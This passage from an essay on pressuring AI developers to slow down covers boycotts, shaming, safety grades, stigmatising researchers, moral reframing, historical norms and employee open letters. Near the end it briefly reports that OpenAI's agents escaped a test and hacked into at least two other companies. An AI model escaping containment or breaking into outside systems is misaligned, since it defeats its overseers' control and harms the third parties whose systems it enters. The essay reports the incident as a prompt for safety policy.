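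If there is no agreed standard, the actor can deny that it did anything wrong. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report, or system card, it said that the model was not at the frontier and did not need one. Outsiders also cannot criticise a breach they cannot see, such as when a laboratory uses a dangerous model only internally. Pressure is also ineffective when it comes from people the actor does not depend on. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, the sociologist Brayden King gives the example of animal rights activists boycotting the fried chicken chain KFC, which did not rely on their business.

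Campaigners most easily forget to let an actor recover its reputation by stopping. The actor weighs the difference, R, between its reputation if it stops and its reputation if it continues. In the earlier example, it would stop only if R were more than 8. Suppose it would lose 12 in reputation by continuing. If critics would forgive it once it stopped, R is 12 and it stops. If they would still hold 9 of the 12 against it, R is only 3 and it continues, even though its critics are just as angry.

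### What protests and boycotts do to companies

King and Sarah Soule measured how investors reacted to 342 protests against listed American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. They used each company's past share price to estimate how its shares would have moved without the protest. From twenty days before a protest to five days after it, the shares returned about 1% less than expected, equivalent to $5 billion for a company worth $500 billion.

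The true effect may be smaller. Some of the companies had also announced earnings, mergers or layoffs in the same weeks, and without those cases the average shortfall was 0.4%. King and Soule call this statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.90 is slightly below the 1.96 that a two-sided test at the 5% level normally requires. They also had no data on protests that the newspaper didn't cover.

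The group a protest concerned mattered more than the number of people who attended. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when a protest concerned workers, and 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers, than in otherwise similar protests about other issues. A company needs both groups to operate. Protests about the environment made no reliable difference, and neither did crowd size. Each additional paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further loss of about 0.1 points. These results are discouraging for anyone protesting about catastrophic risk, since most of the potential victims are neither the company's workers nor its customers.

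A fall in share price also doesn't mean that a company has changed its conduct. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined which boycotts won concessions, using a sample drawn from boycotts of large public companies that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) gave in. Companies gave in more often when the boycott received a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

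King's later work gives a lower success rate. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) covers 133 boycotts against 177 companies, and about 25% of the boycotts produced a concession. The companies' shares fell by 0.5% on average after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Both samples contain only boycotts that reached national newspapers, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably much lower.

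Coverage may not fully explain why companies give in. Journalists may prefer stories in which the company already looks guilty, and such a company might have given in anyway. A concession can also generate coverage.

The demands were often modest too. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes how Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement showing a black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses, concessions that did not require it to give up its main business.

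A company can also try to repair its image with favourable claims that dilute the accusation without mentioning it. After Christian campaigners boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes they considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies responded by publicising more of their good works.

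Admired companies are the most exposed to criticism. The Kellogg School reports that boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking received 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. King advises admired companies to concede early. Similarly, an AI developer known for caution has more to lose from criticism than one that never claimed to be careful. A campaign that targets the developer it can influence most may therefore slow the more careful developer and leave the other alone.

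The method may also become less effective with frequent use. In 2017, when activists on both sides of American politics were announcing boycotts unusually often, King told Northwestern IPR that companies might do better to wait until the public's attention moved on.

### When states are shamed by friends and by rivals

Governments want aid, allies and respect rather than customers. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined whether public criticism improved human rights in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded when the United Nations, Amnesty International and the Western press singled out a government, and what that government did afterwards.

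Some governments improved political rights after being criticized, for instance by holding elections, but murder, torture and disappearances usually continued and sometimes increased. Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. A government can schedule an election more easily than it can control every police station. Some rulers also used terror to win the elections that foreign critics had pressed them to hold.

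Critics focus on places where things are bad and getting worse, so some of the later abuses might have happened anyway. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. Still, her second explanation is a warning for any campaign that asks for one visible improvement. For example, an AI company could publish the safety plan its critics want, then shorten its tests to make up the lost time.

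The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that a rival risks little by criticising, because it has no friendship to lose and gains if the target looks bad. Its criticism can backfire if citizens of the target country take it as an attack on the nation, because their leader may then become more popular by defying it. Criticism from an ally is more believable because the ally risks the friendship by making it, and it also threatens a relationship that the target values.

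Terman and Erik Voeten tested part of this in 2018 with records of the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members review each other's human rights. Governments were gentler with their strategic partners, but they accepted recommendations from partners more often than substantively identical ones from countries with weaker ties. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so the records do not show that partners improved anyone's conduct. They do suggest that shaming so often disappoints because the governments with the most influence are the least willing to use it.

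If companies behave like states in this respect, the best people to criticise an AI developer are its investors, large customers and respected former employees. Criticism from a competitor, or from a group that wants to close the company, is easier to dismiss. Nobody has tested this. A company also has no nation to rally behind it, although its staff may defend it in much the same way.

### Grading the AI developers

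The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

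| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− |

Most grades rose over the year, but the indicators and the panel also changed, which may explain some of the difference. No company got higher than a D in either 2025 edition on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

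The index supplies a standard and makes breaches visible, but its audience puts little pressure on companies. It is hard to find a customer who left a developer because of a low grade, and when every company does badly on existential safety, none looks worse than its rivals. The grades also depend on what outsiders can read, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy it already had, which is useful to the public but makes the product no safer. The Institute has also called for a halt to the largest AI projects, so a company with a poor grade can dismiss it as an opponent.

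Researchers can overestimate the effects of scorecards even when the scorecards have an audience. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and found that a salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before the grades appeared. After allowing for the outbreak, they found no evidence that the grades had made anyone healthier.

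The same difficulty arises when an AI company publishes a missing document after criticism. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. When reporters pointed this out, Google said it would publish the card once the model was generally available. But it published a short card on 16 April, about two months before general availability, and a fuller one later that month, after experts had called the first too thin.

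Google was always going to publish something, so the critics can't take credit for the model card itself. But it appeared earlier than Google had said it would, and the fuller version came soon after a specific complaint, so criticism plausibly led Google to publish the documents sooner. The criticism didn't delay the model, which was already in use.

The cause is harder to identify for xAI, Elon Musk's company. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and had already missed its own May deadline for finishing a safety framework. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called its conduct irresponsible and reckless. On 20 August xAI published both documents.

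This looks like a counterexample to Terman's argument, which implies that criticism from competitors should have been easy to defy. But xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice on 31 July, and the Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect two days later. The law, the critics or xAI's slow schedule could each explain the timing. An internal email, or a comparison with a similar company that faced the same law but no criticism, might settle the question. OpenAI faced similar complaints over GPT-4.1 and did not produce a system card for it.

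Each time, the critics asked for a document, which takes a developer a few weeks of work. None of these cases is evidence that criticism can make a developer give up a profitable model.

### Should the people who build superintelligence be outcasts?

Some campaigners want to go much further than grades. *Stigmatisation* means making an activity, or the people who do it, morally disreputable. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller explained how this might happen to AI in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse to provoke public disgust, which would then cut off what the companies need:

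- Researchers would leave for other computing jobs, because friends, partners and landlords would avoid them.
- Investors would sell, as some already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- Suppliers, from cloud companies to law firms, would refuse the business to protect their own names.
- Governments would find it easier to pass laws and agree treaties.

Miller thinks AI researchers are especially vulnerable to hostility because they are used to high status and have other well-paid careers open to them. People in fields that have been unpopular for decades, such as behaviour genetics, have by contrast learned to put up with it. Miller rules out violence because the movement would lose its moral advantage.

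The 2023 essay took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but Miller has since called for one. He wants people to call those who lead, fund or work for these companies evil, including those who do safety work. Later, people should offer them redemption if they leave, report what they saw and join the opposition. He argues that a decade of friendly persuasion has failed to slow the companies down. He also thinks the public will not believe in a threat to their children if the people warning about it stay on good terms with those responsible.

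Miller's historical examples are less encouraging than they look. He says stigma made it easy to ban chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. But gas had already killed and injured soldiers in large numbers, and hardly anybody wanted cloned children. AI is in great demand, and the catastrophe Miller fears has not happened. Investors have not been put off so far. Anthropic raised about $30 billion from private investors in February 2026, even though its chief executive had warned of catastrophe. Miller was predicting events up to 2043, though, so his prediction may still come true.

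The main worry about his proposal is that it would damage relations between the two sides. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a forum post, distinguishes conflict from enmity. People in conflict may still look for a settlement, but enemies stop looking because they assume the other side will never accept one. Telling two groups that they are enemies can help make them so. The post's public example is a message in which the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would throw him away "like used toilet paper" if they could. A slowdown would require those companies and governments to make agreements and trust each other to keep them.

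Some readers of the post replied that enmity is often already one-sided. If a company is treating the public as expendable, the public is worse off for not noticing, and fighting back may give the company its first reason to negotiate. Another reply was that people who avoid mentioning hostility in order to keep good relations will mislead others. For example, the leaders of two companies may detest each other, and a plan that relies on their cooperation should take this into account.

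A second objection is that stigma may drive out the most cautious researchers. Imagine a laboratory with 30 researchers who worry about catastrophe and 70 who do not. If stigma drives out half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others, the laboratory shrinks to 78 people, and the worried share falls from 30% to 19%. The laboratory is then slower but less cautious. Whether this makes the world safer depends on what the worried staff were achieving. Miller thinks their work mostly improves the company's image, in which case losing them does no harm. But losing them could do great harm if they were the ones finding faults and delaying releases.

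The same thing could happen between companies. Karnofsky told Miller that partial progress could be worse than none if it slowed only the more cautious companies. King's finding about admired companies makes this a realistic concern, since the stigma would affect the companies with the best reputations first.

In one online discussion of Miller's proposal, an alignment researcher at OpenAI said he was one of the people it was meant to deter, and it only made him less willing to talk to its supporters. His reaction is what the critics would predict, but it is one man's account. Researchers who had quietly turned down a job at OpenAI out of shame would have had no reason to join the discussion.

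Some of the disagreement is about whether to condemn the person or only the work. Another participant was happy to say "The work you're doing is evil" but not to call the researcher evil, because someone condemned for their character has little to gain by changing jobs. The criminologist John Braithwaite drew a similar distinction in 1989 between shaming that condemns the act and then takes the offender back, and shaming that makes the person an outcast. He argued that outcasts tend to seek out other outcasts. Miller offers researchers a way back, but only if they break with former colleagues and join a campaign against them. By the earlier reasoning about R, a campaign that also welcomed people who only resigned would give more researchers a reason to leave.

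### Stating the danger plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, recommends having the courage to be blunt about the danger while staying polite to the listener. He advises people who fear extinction to tell a senator so, add that the senator is free to disagree, and offer to work together on whatever they do agree about. He thinks people who talk only about a milder danger, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, waste the meeting and sound evasive. He describes a dinner at which guests made cautious remarks to an elected official about Iran's nuclear programme, and the official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out.

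His main evidence is the response to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. This surprised Soares and a friend in policy work who had thought such language too extreme for Washington. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so publicly. Endorsing a book is also a much smaller sacrifice for a retired official than slowing down would be for a company.

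Soares and his friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who helped draft it, thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians took the bill for ordinary red tape because it didn't mention the real danger. He admits that the veto fits both views. A commenter objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. The commenter also found it irritating when speakers treated a disputed claim as obvious. Soares accepted that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe.

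His approach leaves a company's leader room to change course, because the leader can agree that the race is reckless without first agreeing that he is wicked. It also gives the audience a standard to judge him by. But the leader faces no penalty unless voters, customers or recruits act on what they have heard.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides make testable predictions. If Miller is right, a developer that becomes a target should have to pay more to recruit, lose applicants to other kinds of software company, and fall behind its own schedule. If his critics are right, most of the people who leave should be cautious ones, other developers should hire the rest of those who leave, and executives should stop meeting people who criticise them. Resignation records, job offers refused, and staff surveys before and after a campaign would help show which predictions hold. If both sides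 are partly right, the important figure would be how much the whole industry slowed for each cautious researcher it lost.

To test the messages themselves, researchers could randomly assign machine learning students to read one of three texts: a plain account of the danger, the same account with a claim that building such systems is wrong, or the same account with a claim that the people who build them are evil. A year later, the researchers could check which students had applied to the leading laboratories and which were still willing to talk to campaigners. Students' answers immediately after reading would be much weaker evidence.

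The closest experiments measured the public's reactions. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in 2020 that extreme protest tactics, such as blocking roads, reduced people's support for the movement that used them. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that a radical group's tactics could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. If so, Miller's campaign could damage its own popularity and still help Soares get people to listen. But the radical tactics in the second study included destroying property, and nobody has shown that calling researchers evil has the same effect, either on the public or on the researchers themselves.

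## Appealing to values and conscience

Campaigners who call AI researchers evil assume that the researchers have a conscience to appeal to. Critics can appeal to a value the actor already holds, for example by reminding a company of its promise to benefit humanity. Persuading the actor to consider the interests of more people is more ambitious. The most ambitious approach is to replace the value that drives the project, such as a founder's wish to be first.

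Widening the circle raises L in the decision rule, which is how bad the actor considers a catastrophe. Replacing the driving value lowers B, the benefit of going ahead. In the earlier example, B was 10 and L was 500, but the added risk was only 0.4% because a rival would probably proceed anyway. For values alone to stop that actor, it would have to consider a catastrophe more than five times as bad, with L above 2,500. Without the rival, any increase in L would be enough.

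Invoking an existing value is usually quickest, because the actor only has to see that restraint follows from what it already believes. Persuading it to extend its moral concern to more people can take decades. People may never give up the value that drives them, so that change may have to wait until somebody else is in charge.

### Arguing from the listener's own outlook

Most people are bad at invoking values they don't share. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberal Americans to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance of a $50 bonus. Most of the arguments (74%) appealed to values that liberals stress, such as fairness, and only 9% appealed to values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, respect for authority and purity. A third of the arguments contradicted conservative values, for instance by telling readers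 to keep their religion out of the law. Conservatives did no better at persuading liberals that English should be the official language. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the listener's values, is not intuitive.

Feinberg and Willer then wrote reframed arguments themselves and measured how far they moved readers who would normally disagree.

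| Position | Readers | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Extra support (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's health care law | Conservatives | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness argument | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps poor people to advance | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | 0.58 |
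| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | History of neckties | 0.42 |

These gains are about a tenth to a seventh of the scale. In the marriage experiment, conservatives who read the loyalty argument were also 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about the history of skiing, so the reframed argument persuaded them. The usual fairness argument had no measurable effect on them.

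The "conservatives" in these results were fairly moderate. The figures are estimates for somebody one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. On a seven-point scale where 4 was moderate, that person scored about 4.7 in the health care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and nobody checked whether they later voted or gave money differently.

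Attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated a 2016 experiment by Wolsko and colleagues, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, which presented conservation as patriotic. In two studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the gap between liberals and conservatives. This is evidence against the method in general, though it doesn't test the four experiments in the table. The theory behind the method is also disputed. In *The Argument and Some Objections*, Butterfill suggests that the evidence for cultural differences in moral psychology may be weak, which would make it puzzling that reframing ever seems to work.

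Some persuaders may not want to reframe an argument to fit the other side's values. When Feinberg and Willer showed people both versions of an argument, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side. But a fifth of those liberals and 6% of those conservatives still would not have sent it, perhaps because they didn't believe it. A listener who discovers that the persuader is insincere may also stop trusting them.

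Appealing to a value people hold can also lead them to the wrong conclusion. For example, an appeal to patriotism may set off the race that Karnofsky fears unless it presents restraint as a form of loyalty.

### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice, so a harder test is whether values can make a state act against its material interests. The most expensive known case is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies then produced 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and freed the colonies' slaves in the 1830s. British governments also spent decades bribing, pressing and occasionally attacking other countries to make them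 end the trade. By 1850 Britain's share of sugar production had fallen to 15%.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the slave trade, mainly of disease, and that it cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The separate items in their table add up to slightly more, 1.95%. The navy, the diplomats and the courts cost only 0.05% a year. Most of the total is business Britain gave up, so the estimate depends on reconstructing sixty years of trade that never took place. But even half of the estimate would be nearly four times what rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, which averaged 0.23% of national income.

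Sympathy for the slaves does not fully explain this sacrifice. Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the 18th century, yet no significant movement against it emerged before the 1780s. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses people who were horrified to learn about the trade and then did nothing. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) argues that a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting individuals to sign petitions and give up slave-grown produce.

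Kaufmann and Pape likewise emphasise guilt and fear at home. Most of the movement's money and energy came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, which also barred them from many offices and university places. Many believed that God would punish England for tolerating slavery, and the loss of the American colonies in 1783 looked like evidence of his anger.

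Britons had come to care enough about enslaved people to condemn slavery, but they became willing to make sacrifices to end it only when they feared that God would punish their own nation. That fear is close to self-interest, since anyone who expects divine punishment has a reason to act even if they care nothing for the victims.

The abolitionists also needed luck in politics. Before 1807 they had only about thirty committed supporters in the House of Commons. Kaufmann and Pape say the abolitionists won through a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. But their cause was popular, and insecure governments gained legitimacy by supporting it. In 1807 conservatives found it easier to give up the slave trade than to let more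 people vote.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave many Dissenters the vote, and they became about 21% of the electorate. Their share was larger than the gap between the two main parties at every election from 1835 to 1857. The Whig government fell in 1841 after it proposed to equalize the duties on sugar, which would have let in more slave-grown sugar from abroad.

The voters' convictions therefore mattered more than those of the ministers, who acted partly to stay in office. A persuader may not need to convert a prime minister who already depends on people with the right values. Kaufmann and Pape think this works best when the rulers are insecure and the movement could plausibly support either party. They acknowledge that they built the theory from a single case, so we can't tell from that case how widely it applies.

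Britain's example did not convert the other slave-trading states. Many signed agreements, but slavers escaped the British navy's patrols by changing flags. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) says the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and at their peak occupied more than 14% of the fleet. Yet slavers carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, acted against the trade in 1850, after British warships entered its harbours and burned slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* draws a more cautious lesson from the Brazilian campaign, stressing conditions in the target country and concluding that governments should use force sparingly, if at all.

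### Does a taboo restrain nuclear weapons?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that deterrence leaves too much unexplained. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead for about ten years, and it later fought North Vietnam and Iraq, neither of which could have retaliated in kind. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Non-nuclear states have also attacked nuclear ones, as Argentina did when it invaded the Falklands, perhaps because they did not expect a nuclear response.

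Tannenwald explains the non-use of nuclear weapons partly by a taboo against using them first. She defines the taboo as the belief that first use is wrong and keeps it separate from the record of non-use, which would otherwise be evidence for itself. She doesn't claim that the taboo explains most of the restraint, only that the restraint can't be explained without it. By marking nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible, the taboo may also make other weapons seem acceptable. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

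In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, and their government resisted any ban on using them, so the taboo against their use did not simply serve the interests of the strongest states. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) gives much of the credit for the taboo to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries that had no bomb.

A sceptic can explain the same restraint without morality. In some wars the United States may have been short of bombs or suitable targets, or afraid of setting a precedent that others would follow. Tannenwald replies that some of these practical worries matter politically only because people already regard the weapon as abhorrent. This may be true, but it makes her theory hard to disprove, because a critic's best evidence that leaders were being prudent can then count as evidence of the taboo.

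Surveys suggest that the American public would not enforce such a taboo. Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a ground invasion might kill 20,000 US soldiers. According to Stanford News (2017), 60% would approve of a strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. Fewer than half preferred this strike to the invasion, but about 59% would have supported a president who ordered it, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. War on the Rocks adds that respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, even if the strike was nuclear.

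These answers are about an imaginary war and come from people who would not have to order a nuclear strike. Tannenwald's claim is mainly about leaders, who could share the taboo even if most voters don't. But the US president can order a strike alone, so if the taboo exists mainly among officials, it depends a great deal on who is president.

### How a norm spreads between states

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how a moral standard, or norm, spreads among governments. In the first stage, norm emergence, committed campaigners persuade a few governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, a norm cascade begins, and others join mainly because they want to be respectable members of international society. In the last stage, internalisation, laws, professional training and habit sustain the norm, and officials no longer argue about it.

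The tipping point comes between emergence and the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that it rarely came before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. It also matters which states have adopted it, because the norm would fail in its purpose without certain critical states. Their example was the campaign against landmines. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by the middle of 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December. Britain and France signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

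Even a norm that seems settled can weaken. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia.

The one-third figure describes past cases, so it is more useful for recognising a tipping point afterwards than for predicting one. It could also mislead people campaigning for limits on AI, because only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced systems. Sixty other governments could endorse a limit without slowing those companies down. The nuclear taboo gives some reason for hope, since countries without the bomb helped to create it. But everyone would know if a state used a nuclear weapon, whereas a company could train a dangerous model without other countries noticing.

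### Honour as a motive

In a cascade, governments act partly because they want respect. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that this motive has ended practices that moral argument could not. One of his cases is duelling, which churchmen and philosophers had condemned for centuries. English law treated a killing in a duel as murder, but gentlemen kept fighting because refusing a challenge was shameful. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while prime minister. Over the next few decades, newspapers made fun of duellists, and men of lower rank took up the custom, so it no longer marked anyone as a gentleman. By the 1850s it had almost disappeared from Britain.

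Appiah says something similar about foot-binding, which had crippled Chinese girls for centuries despite criticism from Chinese writers. In the 1890s reformers such as Kang Youwei argued that it was making China look ridiculous to other nations. Members of anti-foot-binding societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

If Appiah is right, the reformers succeeded by changing what honour required, without getting anyone to stop caring about it. They appealed to a value people already held, which may be why customs that had survived for centuries ended within a generation or two. Moral argument still played a part, because reformers used it to tell people what they ought to be ashamed of.

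Other scholars explain the end of foot-binding differently. The political scientist Gerry Mackie pointed out in 1996 that no family could safely stop binding alone while husbands demanded bound feet. The societies' promises solved this by guaranteeing husbands for unbound daughters. He cites a rural district where the share of bound girls fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to almost none by 1919. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed about 1,800 elderly women for a 2017 book, give an economic reason. Binding kept young girls sitting at their spinning and weaving, and factory-made cloth removed the need for their work. British army officers also had a practical reason to avoid duelling after 1844, when the army tightened its rules so that those who fought risked dismissal.

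These explanations don't rule out honour, and Mackie would predict a sudden collapse whatever first persuaded people to make the promise. But a campaigner who copied only the ridicule could miss the part that had the most effect.

Honour can also motivate people to take the dangerous course. Appiah himself discusses families who murder female relatives to protect their good name. Some defenders of Britain's anti-slavery patrols appealed to national prestige in 1850, but governments also build weapons for prestige. If AI researchers most admire whoever builds the most powerful system, their sense of honour will speed up the race until they admire something else.

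### When employees object

Employees may be better placed than outsiders to change what their colleagues admire, and they can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

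The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although executives hoped for much larger ones later. Google had more than $100 billion in annual revenue, so it could easily afford to give up the contract, and it badly needed its engineers. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

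Employees who object often don't know how many colleagues agree with them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 why this matters. Suppose one of 100 employees will sign a letter alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 sign. If the employee who needed one earlier signature instead needs two, only the first person signs, even though the staff's values have barely changed.

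Google and OpenAI employees tried to solve this problem across companies in early 2026 with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The government was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the signatories said that officials were dividing the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and that this worked only "if none of us know where the others stand". Secrecy rules can also keep people from knowing where others stand. In an earlier letter, covered in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, current and former employees said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies.

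Employees of rival companies also signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Amodei had also signed.

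The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for a slowdown if one ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign without thinking that a slowdown was needed yet. They asked for less than some headlines suggested. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

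OpenAI supported the idea as a company. It said in a statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic's leader, Amodei, signed the letter. The Google and Meta employees who signed could not commit their employers.

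It is hard to tell how much of this was due to conscience. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the company paused some training. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were also agreeing with some of the most senior people in their companies, so signing was much safer for them than it had been for the Google employees who opposed their own management in 2018.

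The letter is better evidence of what the signatories think is stopping them. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. People in that position may already care enough about the danger, so another appeal to their conscience will achieve little unless somebody can also reassure them that their rivals will slow down too. If a company refused to slow down even after the others had agreed to, its employees could still refuse to work on a particular model, which would be a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

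## Combining the measures and choosing their order

A single measure would usually fail against the actor in the running example, which gains 10 by going ahead and counts the added harm as only 2. The table shows how much the actor loses by going ahead when outsiders use several measures together. The actor stops once the loss is greater than the gain.

| Measures | Cost | Benefit | Does it stop? |
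|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | No |
| Belief: its own risk and the rival's each seem to be 8%, up from 2% | 8 | 10 | No |
| Values: a catastrophe counts as 800, up from 500 | 3.2 | 10 | No |
| Expected penalty of 4 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Reputational loss of 3 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Values and penalty | 7.2 | 10 | No |
| Values, penalty and reputation | 10.2 | 10 | Barely |
| Belief and penalty | 12 | 10 | Yes |
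| Belief and values | 12.8 | 10 | Yes |
| Belief, values and penalty | 16.8 | 10 | Yes |
| Belief, values and penalty, but a rival seems 95% likely to race | 7.2 | 10 | No |
| Penalty, plus a safer substitute | 6 | 5 | Yes |

The table uses illustrative numbers to show how the measures interact. It does not rank them, since a larger penalty would have stopped the actor without the other measures.

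When the actor thinks its own system and the rival's are equally dangerous, the cost of proceeding simplifies to

p × (1 − q) × L + F + R

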